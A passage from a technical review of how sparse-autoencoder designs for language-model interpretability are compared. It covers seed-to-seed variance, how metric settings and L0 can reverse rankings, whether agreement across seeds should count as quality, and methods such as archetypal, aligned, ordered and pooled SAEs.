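BatchTopK almost certainly reconstructs better than Matryoshka at this sparsity. The gap of two percentage points of explained variance is the smallest in the table, but it is one of the most reliable because it is roughly 70 to 100 times the spread between seeds that Delisle and Tan found on GPT-2 and Naihin and Stambler found on Qwen3-8B. Gemma-2-2B could be noisier than those models, but it would have to be dozens of times noisier to put this result in doubt.

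There is no such estimate of the variation between runs for absorption. Chanin left the metric out because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality. But a gap of 0.44 is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between runs would have to be about 0.16 for two equally good designs to differ by at least that much even 5% of the time. Bussmann and colleagues also found less absorption at other sparsities, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

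The SCR result is harder to judge. In the reseed experiment, a public SAE with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.263 at N = 20, with a minimum reliable difference of 0.03. A 30% margin on a score of that size would be about 0.08, well above that minimum, but the minimum accounts only for chance variation in the evaluation. In the twelve Matryoshka runs, seeds accounted for 68% of the variance at this setting, but a share of variance doesn't give the size of the differences between seeds in SCR points. The advantage also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

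Single runs are most likely to mislead on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues write that its scores fall within a narrow range and barely distinguish the designs. They recommend comparing designs across several sparsities, partly to rule out statistical noise, and this does help. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at all five sparsities. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, one design or the other would win all five with probability 1 in 16. Winning all five is therefore reasonable evidence, but it falls short of the usual 5% standard, and the comparisons aren't fully independent because they share training data and test texts.

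The two papers are also not independent replications. Bussmann and colleagues took their baseline SAEs from the SAEBench suite and trained the Matryoshka SAEs with the same data order. An unlucky BatchTopK run would therefore make Matryoshka look better in both papers.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained five SAE designs with five seeds at every sparsity on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with artificial activations. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE because no language model has to run. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best and did best on probing, despite reconstructing the activations poorly, which is the same pattern as on Gemma-2-2B. About two thirds of the artificial features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Matryoshka SAEs were designed for this structure, so the experiment may favour them more than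 real activations would.

A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that absorption and RAVEL disentanglement still favour Matryoshka after the audit of SAEBench. Absorption is the stronger evidence. RAVEL met the audit's standard for separating similar designs, but fails it when each training run counts as one observation. A large gap on RAVEL could still be real, and repeated runs of both architectures on the same language model would test this. Chanin lists that experiment as future work.

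## Can a change of settings reverse a ranking?

Repeated training runs show whether one design consistently scores higher than another under the same settings. Under different settings, the ranking may reverse just as consistently. These settings can be part of the metric, such as the number of latents a probe may use, or part of training, such as the target L0.

### How metric settings change the order

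The SCR ranking of the two public Gemma SAEs that Chanin rescored reverses depending on N, the number of latents the evaluator ablates. Each score is an average of five evaluations.

| N | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

At N = 50, the smaller dictionary leads by about twice the minimum reliable difference for five evaluations of each dictionary. At N = 500, the larger dictionary leads by 0.049, just above the minimum of about 0.044.

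In the SCR task with gender and profession, ablating too few latents leaves much of the gender information in place, while ablating too many also removes latents that the classifier needs to recognise professions. The score therefore tends to rise and then fall as N, the number of ablated latents, increases, and it peaks at a different N for each dictionary. Width may explain the smaller SAE's early peak, since 500 latents are 3% of its dictionary and less than 1% of the larger one. When Karvonen and colleagues compared designs at a single width, the differences were consistent from N = 5 to N = 50 but not at N = 500.

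In sparse probing, the corresponding setting is k, the number of latents the classifier may use. Suppose half of the test texts are in French. Dictionary A has one latent that activates on 85% of the French texts and on nothing else. Dictionary B has one latent that activates only on French news and another that activates only on French fiction, and each covers half of the French texts. With k = 1, A scores 92.5% and B scores 75%. With k = 2, B scores 100%, and A stays at 92.5% if it has no other useful latent. Both values of k are valid, but with k = 1 a dictionary scores well only if a single latent captures the concept, while with larger values it can also score well if several latents capture it together.

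Chanin found that four closely related Matryoshka variants ranked differently at k = 1 and k = 10, with a rank correlation of −0.4 between the two orderings. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because two random orderings of four dictionaries have a correlation of −0.4 or lower in 9 of 24 cases. The orderings also come from one training seed, and scores at k = 1 depend much more on the seed than on the variant.

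### Scores that fall during training

Chanin requires a good metric's score to rise as a dictionary trains, and TPP and SCR often fail this test. The table shows the change in score per billion training tokens, after the first 100 million, for two SAEs with k = 50.

| Score | Design | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | BatchTopK | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
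| TPP | Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR | BatchTopK | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR | Matryoshka | +0.022 | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

These declines are too large to be noise from reseeding. At N = 10, the BatchTopK SAE's SCR score falls by about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference for single evaluations.

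Chanin infers from the decline at N = 500 that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but the slopes don't show this because they leave out the start of training. At N = 10, a random dictionary had an SCR of about zero, so the score probably rises steeply at first and then declines.

A falling score could also be correct, because training lowers the loss and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better latents. But scores on sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement all rose during training for the same SAEs, so if the dictionaries did get worse, these three metrics didn't detect it.

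### Checking the settings against known features

To find out which setting ranks dictionaries correctly, researchers need data for which they know the right answer. *SynthSAEBench* provides this with 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, which serve as the true features. Each artificial activation is

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength on this input and b is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero, and about 34 features are active at a time.

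The SAE trains only on the activations, and the researcher compares its latents with the true directions afterwards. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is calculated in the same way as PW-MCC, but with the true features in place of a second run. An F1 score measures whether each latent is active on the same inputs as its closest true feature.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs at seven L0 values, and built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR metrics. One probing task, for example, is to predict whether feature 1,347 is active. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC at k = 1, 4 and 16 for probing and N = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

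| Score | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR mostly gives better dictionaries higher scores when it ablates 10 latents (N = 10), but mostly gives them lower scores at N = 500. The correlation between score and quality is already negative (−0.31) at N = 50. SCR is seriously flawed even at N = 10, because a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so most of the ten ablated latents represent something else.

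For sparse probing, the best number of latents (k) depends on the concept. With k = 16, almost every SAE detects a single feature with over 99% accuracy, so they are hard to rank. Combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098" are harder to detect, and for these the larger k ranks dictionaries better. Nobody knows whether a real concept such as "is a professor" corresponds to one feature of a language model or to several.

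TPP seems to work best at N = 500, but its correlation with the F1 score there is −0.49. It also correlates more strongly with MCC (+0.71) when the tasks use rare features that the SAEs are too narrow to learn, which shouldn't happen with a metric of dictionary quality.

All these correlations reflect differences in both design and L0. MCC tends to rise or level off as L0 increases, so a score could correlate well with MCC by tracking L0 while ranking the designs wrongly at any given L0. Some entries also probably use only 15 of the SAEs, as the paper's plots for non-standard settings do. SCR at N = 10 and N = 500 used all 35.

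Even the batch size used to train the probes affects SCR's correlation with MCC. The number of passes through the data is fixed, so a probe trained with batches of 64 gets a quarter as many updates as one trained with the standard 16. At N = 10, the correlation was 0.72 with batches of 8, 0.79 with 16, 0.70 with 32 and 0.54 with 64.

This comparison used one random set of tasks and 39 dictionaries: the 35 SAEs, three damaged controls and the perfect dictionary. Across three sets of tasks, the correlation for the standard batch size averaged 0.64, so the other two sets must have averaged about 0.57. Drawing new tasks therefore seems to change the correlation about as much as quadrupling the batch size.

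### What doesn't carry over to language models

The results on artificial data don't show which N to use on a language model. Ablating 500 latents removes 12% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents but less than 1% of one with 65,536, so SCR could start to rank dictionaries backwards at a very different N. Autointerp and RAVEL can't be tested this way because they need real text or a real language model.

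The artificial features are also linear directions by construction, but some features of language models may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features to include or how strongly to correlate them. The *SynthSAEBench* documentation describes the benchmark as a complement to tests on language models, not a replacement.

Changing how the artificial data is generated can change which design leads. In *SynthSAEBench*, standard SAEs with an L1 penalty had the highest MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely between inputs, although the paper describes Matryoshka's lead on MCC and F1 as stable across its variations of the data. In a separate artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

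The usefulness of SCR may depend on the data too. On three variations of the artificial data, its correlation with MCC at N = 10 was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be explained by noise from the choice of tasks. But each value comes from only five trained SAEs, and if the true correlation were 0.65 in every case, all three values would be within about 1.2 standard errors of it. The result is a reason to be cautious about SCR, but it doesn't prove that SCR fails on some kinds of data.

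### Is there a correct L0?

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare reconstruction at several values. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a given dictionary has a correct L0, and that training at other values produces incorrect latents.

Suppose a model has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half of the inputs contain only the first feature, giving the activation (1, 0), and the other half contain both, giving (1, 1). The true L0 is 1.5, but the SAE can use only one latent per input. With the correct dictionary, it reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on (1, 1). If its second latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it reconstructs both inputs perfectly. Training therefore favours a latent that mixes the two features.

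The same thing happened in an experiment with 50 artificial features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88, so a ranking by reconstruction would put the correct dictionary last. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialised an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, but its latents still drifted into mixtures of features. Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but many latents remain correct.

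How L0 changes during training can also matter. With a true L0 of 11, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many incorrect latents. Two papers could therefore report the same final L0 for different dictionaries because their warm-up schedules differed.

For real language models the true L0 is unknown, so the evidence is indirect. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents did best on sparse probing at an L0 of around 200, with three seeds at each L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If 200 is about right, the BatchTopK SAEs whose SCR fell during training had too low an L0. Their latents may then really have become more mixed, but nobody has tested this explanation.

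The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. Comparing a narrow and a wide dictionary at the same L0 can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

### When the curves cross

Two designs can respond differently to L0. In this invented example, each number is a sparse probing accuracy averaged over so many runs that noise is negligible:

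| Design | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

A scores 0.04 higher than B at an L0 of 40, but B scores 0.05 higher at 160, so two papers that each used one of these values would rank the designs differently. More seeds would only strengthen the evidence for both results. Averaging over L0 doesn't settle the ranking, because the average depends on the range. B has the higher average over all five values (0.736 to 0.730), but A has the higher average without the last one (0.743 to 0.730).

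Published comparisons also depend on L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on most concept detection and disentanglement metrics at L0 from 40 to 200, but often lost their lead above 200. ReLU SAEs, which trail on most metrics, had the best single-latent probing scores of all designs at L0 above 200. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar probing scores at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at high L0. They suspect that JumpReLU benefits from its separate threshold for each latent.

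Matching L0 exactly can also be difficult for designs that control it indirectly through a sparsity penalty, rather than setting it directly as TopK designs do. Karvonen and colleagues note that their SAEs may miss the target L0. Where a curve is steep, a small miss can look like a difference between designs. *SynthSAEBench* avoids most of this problem by automatically adjusting the penalty during training until the SAE reaches its target.

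### Learning rate, tokens and dead latents

Karvonen and colleagues trained the designs with a shared recipe, which may suit some of them better than others. They never varied the learning rate, so the results can't show whether another rate would change the ranking.

The token budget can also favour one design. In the table of slopes above, SCR at N = 10 falls by 0.065 per billion tokens for BatchTopK and rises by 0.005 for Matryoshka, so each additional billion tokens moves the comparison by 0.07 in Matryoshka's favour. Dictionaries of different widths are also harder to compare, because SAEBench trains narrow and wide ones on the same number of tokens, and the wide ones may need more.

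The method used to revive dead latents is easy to overlook and can have a large effect on scores. On *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs did worse at an L0 of 15, apparently because many latents were dead. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses. But in a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, and they miss much more than the full dictionary does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested group its own auxiliary loss. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the scores, especially at low L0, so Matryoshka SAEs would have looked worse in the same comparison with the standard loss.

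### Ten tries against one

Improving the training recipe for only one design can make a comparison unfair. Suppose two designs are equally good, and their scores vary in the same way between configurations and training runs. A team tries ten configurations of its new design and reports the best, but trains the baseline only once. The new design then wins with probability 10/11, or about 91%, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

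If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In Naihin and Stambler's Qwen3 runs, the gap in single-latent sparse probing scores between one run of each encoder had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If both encoders are equally noisy, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best of ten such runs would then score an average of 2 points above the mean by chance alone. Real differences between configurations would add to this.

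Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds removes the part of its lead that came from a lucky run, but not the part that came from better settings. Trying ten configurations of the baseline might have improved it too.

*SynthSAEBench* is an example of unequal tuning, though probably an unintentional one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the JumpReLU SAEs' initial threshold, bandwidth (which affects how the threshold learns) and starting latent size for the artificial data. Matryoshka received the new auxiliary loss, while BatchTopK kept the standard one. The finding that JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well therefore comes from comparing JumpReLU with tuned settings to BatchTopK with a largely standard recipe. The paper doesn't report how many settings the researchers tried for each design.

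Few SAE papers give enough information to count the attempts. Song and colleagues tuned every design, but they tuned for agreement between seeds, which could favour different settings from a search for high probing scores. Karvonen and colleagues show one way to give every dictionary the same number of tries. Their unlearning metric tests 16 combinations of settings on each SAE and keeps the best result. Chanin estimates that the whole audit project, including unreported exploratory runs, used two to three times the computing time of the published experiments.

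## Should agreement across seeds count in a dictionary's favour?

Song and colleagues regard agreement between seeds as a mark of quality, so they tuned their SAEs for it. They want researchers to report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity, using PW-MCC, which pairs the latents of two runs one-to-one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful division of activation space out of several possible ones. If a second run learns different latents, they think it has found another division, and they don't count either run as a failure.

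### The case for consistency

Song and colleagues argue that much SAE research already relies on agreement. People share dictionaries along with explanations of their latents, and they steer or edit language models through single latents. If those latents appear in only one run, the results depend on that run. PW-MCC can also help choose a sparsity level. Reconstruction keeps improving as k, the number of active latents, increases, but agreement drops when k is too small or too large. Song and colleagues make an exception for one-off projects with a fixed design, where longer training may be a better use of the budget.

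Their theoretical argument concerns TopK SAEs that reconstruct their data perfectly. A dictionary meets the spark condition if two different codes with at most k active latents never give the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries both meet it and the data contain enough suitable combinations of latents, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their vectors. A sufficient number of examples is

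n = k · C(F, k)²

where F is the number of latents and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 latents with three active, this is 3 × 560², or 940,800. For a real dictionary the number is astronomically large and reconstruction is never perfect, so the theorem shows only that agreement is possible in principle.

In an artificial test with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions, 50,000 examples were enough for TopK SAEs to reach an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features. ReLU SAEs reached 0.63, but a random dictionary would score roughly 0.6 because 16 directions are so crowded in eight dimensions, so the ReLU SAEs had recovered almost nothing. A badly chosen penalty could be the reason. Agreement between runs rose and fell with the SAEs' accuracy during training, which is the main evidence that PW-MCC can stand in for accuracy when the true features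 are unknown.

A dictionary that is too wide can match the true features well but agree less across seeds. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95 but PW-MCC was 0.77. Spare latents can represent the same feature in several ways, and these differ from run to run. PW-MCC also averages over all 160 latents, while the accuracy score covers only the best 80. A dictionary that contains nearly every feature could therefore score lower on consistency than a narrower one that contains fewer.

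Rewarding agreement may also favour common concepts. When Song and colleagues made some groups of features more frequent than others, the number of latents for a group grew with its frequency to the power of about 1.34, so a group twice as common got about 2.5 times as many latents. The SAEs learned the rarest features inconsistently or not at all. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups or low-resource languages could look unreliable for this reason.

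They also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings on Pythia-160M, where their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of about 0.80. A language model rated how alike the explanations of two paired latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those just below averaged 4.1. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

### What another run leaves out

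Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents that didn't recur between runs. One latent in their first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the second run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. They picked this example for its high score, but there are others, so each run misses some latents that a person would find meaningful.

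The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An average cosine of 0.80 is possible even when many latents have no close match, so high consistency can coexist with several valid dictionaries. The positions differ on what designers should aim for. Song and colleagues would favour the more consistent of two otherwise similar designs. If several sets of latents describe the activations equally well, as in the examples of features that share a plane, that preference could reward a design for always learning the same arbitrary set.

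### Agreement without quality

Runs would agree perfectly, with a PW-MCC of exactly 1, if they all kept the same random decoder vectors and trained only the encoder. But such a dictionary reconstructs far worse than a fully trained one, as Korznikov and colleagues found with frozen-decoder SAEs.

Li built a similar case for vision encoders by copying trained SAEs and shuffling the encoder vectors among the latents. Every latent in the copy had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match in the original, but no pair passed the test of whether removing either latent has the same effect. Two dictionaries can therefore have identical decoder directions even when none of their matched latents are active on the same inputs.

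Agreement that training really produces can also come with worse reconstruction. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed worse at similar L0, so ranking by stability alone would favour the ReLU SAEs. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between agreement and reconstruction in their experiments, but don't rule one out elsewhere.

The best argument for counting agreement is a control in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the latents were unstable but could still get high autointerp scores, so someone with only those scores could mistake them for meaningful ones.

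Autointerp may have failed partly because of the test itself. With the mix of test texts that the paper lists, a scorer could do well by always answering "active". The control supports using agreement as a check that a dictionary should pass, provided the runs start independently. It doesn't show that a dictionary with 62% stable latents is better than one with 52%, because distinguishing a trained model from a random one is much easier than ranking two reasonable designs.

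### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Independent starting points are at the centre of a dispute about one of the best-known remedies. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on the vision encoder DINOv2 from four seeds and found an average matched cosine of only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important latent for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run. Their remedy requires every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations:

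D = WA

Here the rows of A are activations, the rows of D are decoder vectors, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1. With the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), a latent could have the vector (1, 1) but not (1, −1). A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance from its weighted average of activations. Fel and colleagues report that this makes SAEs about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods without worsening reconstruction.

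Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the agreement to the decoders' starting point. In practice, the method averages a limited number of cluster centres instead of all activations, and each decoder vector starts at one centre. Every seed uses the same centres, so all runs start with identical decoders. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start far apart move closer together. Runs that start with the same decoder can show only stability.

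They then removed the constraint and kept the shared start. The table gives the average cosine after one-to-one pairing, calculated as one minus their reported distance.

| SAE | Cosine, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Cosine, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
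| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres agrees more across seeds than the archetypal SAE does, and it reconstructs better. The archetypal constraint therefore isn't needed for the agreement, and on Pythia it lowers explained variance considerably.

In another experiment, archetypal SAEs started from different random decoders. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, their average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal SAEs moved closer together, but more slowly than the TopK SAEs.

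Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the metric because it would make unrelated dictionaries built from cluster centres look somewhat alike. Activations share a large common component, so the centres all point partly in the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardization step that would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

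The table is strong evidence that the shared start accounts for the agreement, because it tests that explanation directly. The evidence that the constraint slows convergence is weaker, because it comes from one layer of one small language model with default settings, and the vision experiments used only images of rabbits. Brzozowski and Chung also propose their own method for making SAEs more stable. But Gerasimov and colleagues separately failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, which fits the low figure for Pythia.

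A shared starting point is reasonable for someone who just wants others to be able to reproduce a dictionary. Publishing the seed or the finished dictionary would also let them do this. Agreement that comes from a shared starting point is weak evidence that the latents reflect the language model.

### Changing how a single SAE trains

Other methods narrow the range of solutions that training can reach. Jedryszek and Crook tested an L2 weight penalty, which made the surviving latents recur more often across seeds, but most of the dictionary's latents died. Their SAEs hold decoder vectors at a fixed length, so the penalty can shrink only the encoder vectors.

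They also tested steering, which adds a latent's decoder vector to the activations while the language model writes. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text moved towards the concept in the latent's explanation. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it, but this comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 regularized latents, which had no valid explanation. Each latent had three attempts. If the attempts for those 115 latents are counted as failures, there were 72 successes in 900 attempts with the penalty and 57 in 900 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

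Average autointerp scores barely changed, and regularized SAEs were often among the best trade-offs on loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. However, five of the six penalty strengths in the sweep were above zero, so regularized SAEs would make up most of the best results even if the penalty had no effect.

Gerasimov and colleagues changed the reconstruction error instead. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, so training places few constraints on latents there. They replaced it with

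rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. At α = 0 this is ordinary squared error, and larger values of α give more weight to the neglected directions. Raising α made TopK SAEs more stable but reduced explained variance substantially.

A method from Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, ties each latent's encoder vector w to its decoder vector d so that their dot product is always 1. If the activation is exactly c times d, the encoder's sum for that latent is then c before biases, which is the right strength to reproduce it. Training adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder vector follows from

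w = a + d · (1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), then a·d is 0.6, w is (1.24, 0.32), and w·d is 1.

On both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed better than standard ones at matched sparsity and had almost no dead latents, while about 20% of the standard SAEs' latents were dead in narrow dictionaries. Aligned SAEs scored higher on SCR at every sparsity on Pythia, but standard SAEs scored slightly higher on Gemma when L0 was below about 110. Aligned TopK SAEs on Gemma also agreed more across seeds throughout training. That comparison averages over the whole dictionary, so some of the gain could come from having fewer dead latents, which may still point in their random starting directions. Comparing only the latents that are not dead would show whether it does.

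The identifiable SAE (iSAE) of Nelson and colleagues makes three changes to TopK. It allows negative activations, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. It adds a penalty that pushes latents active on the same input closer to perpendicular. One version also computes the code in five steps instead of one, which gives it a more powerful encoder. The table shows results on Pythia-160M as these changes are added one at a time. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one, averaged over inputs.

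| Version | Squared error | Matched cosine | Overlap | Sparse probing | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| Plus penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| Plus five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

Nelson and colleagues claim lower reconstruction error and better stability in their abstract, but on Pythia neither version of the iSAE achieves both. Compared with TopK, the one-step version is more stable but reconstructs worse, while the five-step version reconstructs better but is less stable. Most of the gain in agreement comes from allowing negative activations. Adding the penalty then reduced the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2.

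TopK also has the highest SCR score. Nelson and colleagues suspect the metric is biased, because setting a latent to zero has a clear meaning only if activations can't be negative.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ordered SAEs, which extend the Matryoshka idea from a few nested groups to every possible one: the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on. This gives each latent a definite place in the order.

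On artificial data with 100 features, the ordered SAE agreed across seeds more than an ordinary TopK SAE did (0.66 against 0.57) and matched the true features better (0.81 against 0.48). It also had by far the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised the researchers because its loss is more restrictive. In a second artificial test, adapted from Song and colleagues, it agreed across seeds about as well as the best other designs but had higher reconstruction error. Part of the first result may therefore come from how well each design was tuned.

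On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds per design, ordered SAEs had early latents that were more consistent across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their overall agreement was lower. The ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstruction, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. They measured agreement and order but did not test performance on SAEBench tasks.

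Wang and colleagues' results on Pythia-70M include another example of trivial stability. Ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on two different text collections reached an agreement of 0.8. The researchers suspect that the later latents hardly moved from their shared starting values, and comparisons with the initial weights support this.

### Combining several runs

Researchers can select what several runs have in common instead of making each run more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of independently trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, dropping any vector with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then filled a new dictionary with the 16,384 vectors that recurred most often and trained it for about 2 million tokens. Its explained variance was almost the same as that of an ordinary SAE given the same extra training.

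| SAEBench metric | Ordinary TopK | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Autointerp | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Chanin's noise measurements on another GPT-2 dictionary imply that a difference in sparse probing must be at least about 0.024 to be reliable, and the gap here is 0.017. The gain in autointerp exceeds the equivalent threshold of about 0.012, though the scoring set-up was different. The scores therefore stayed roughly the same, except that autointerp probably improved.

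This is the most convincing evidence that a dictionary can be more stable without reconstructing worse. A dictionary made from the least recurrent vectors did worse than a randomly initialised SAE trained for the same 2 million tokens. The stability requires several complete training runs, though a modest number was enough. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

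Lim and colleagues' predictor could reduce the number of training runs needed for such selection. When a classifier fitted to one dictionary was applied to a dictionary from another seed, its AUC was within 0.0013 of that of a classifier fitted to the second dictionary. Researchers might therefore need to do repeated runs only once for each training recipe.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a simpler ensemble method, by Gadgil and colleagues, that combines the latents of several SAEs without removing duplicates. This keeps latents that a single run would miss, which fits Paulo and Belrose's view of a dictionary, but it also keeps unstable ones.

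Two further methods make SAEs agree by letting them influence each other. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar latents. They also describe distilled Matryoshka SAEs, which train in cycles and carry the most influential latents forward with frozen encoder vectors. One such run ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. Both methods produce some of the agreement by design, so a fair measure of stability would require repeating the whole procedure from new seeds and comparing the results.

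### Would steadier latents make rankings steadier?

The results for these methods concern agreement between latents and the level of benchmark scores. A ranking would become more reliable only if the variation in scores between seeds shrank relative to the gaps between designs, and it is still an assumption that these methods have that effect. One could test this by training several designs with and without one of the methods, from several seeds each, and checking whether the designs finish in the same order more often with the method.

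The assumption is most plausible for sparse probing with one latent. If every run learned the same latent for French text, the score for that task would no longer depend on which run learned a good one. Agreement would help reconstruction rankings much less, because reconstruction scores barely differ between seeds even when under half of the latents match. Probing scores don't always depend on agreement either. In Nelson and colleagues' table, sparse probing scores vary by only 0.003 between the four versions, while the overlap ranges from 0.375 to 0.631.

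Starting every run of a design from the same cluster centres could make rankings look more reliable than they are. The scores will probably vary less between runs, but every run shares any advantage or disadvantage of those centres. Error bars based on these runs would leave out the variation due to the choice of centres, and a design could rank first with every seed because of one lucky set.

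## How many runs does a fair comparison need, and what should it report?

Someone choosing between two trained dictionaries can score each several times and take the better one. Training more dictionaries would not help them compare the two they have. A claim that one architecture beats another also covers dictionaries that nobody has trained yet, so testing it requires repeated training. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a study of five deep-learning tasks, and most of their advice applies only to the second case.

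### More runs or more evaluations?

Suppose a researcher trains S dictionaries of one design and scores each of them E times. If the errors are independent, the variance of the mean score is

training variance / S + evaluation variance / (S × E)

More evaluations shrink only the second term, while more training runs shrink both. For single-latent sparse probing on the larger Gemma SAE, Chanin measured an evaluation standard deviation of 0.009. The table combines this with an assumed standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs.

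| Training runs | Evaluations per run | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0135 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.0104 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0078 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0065 |
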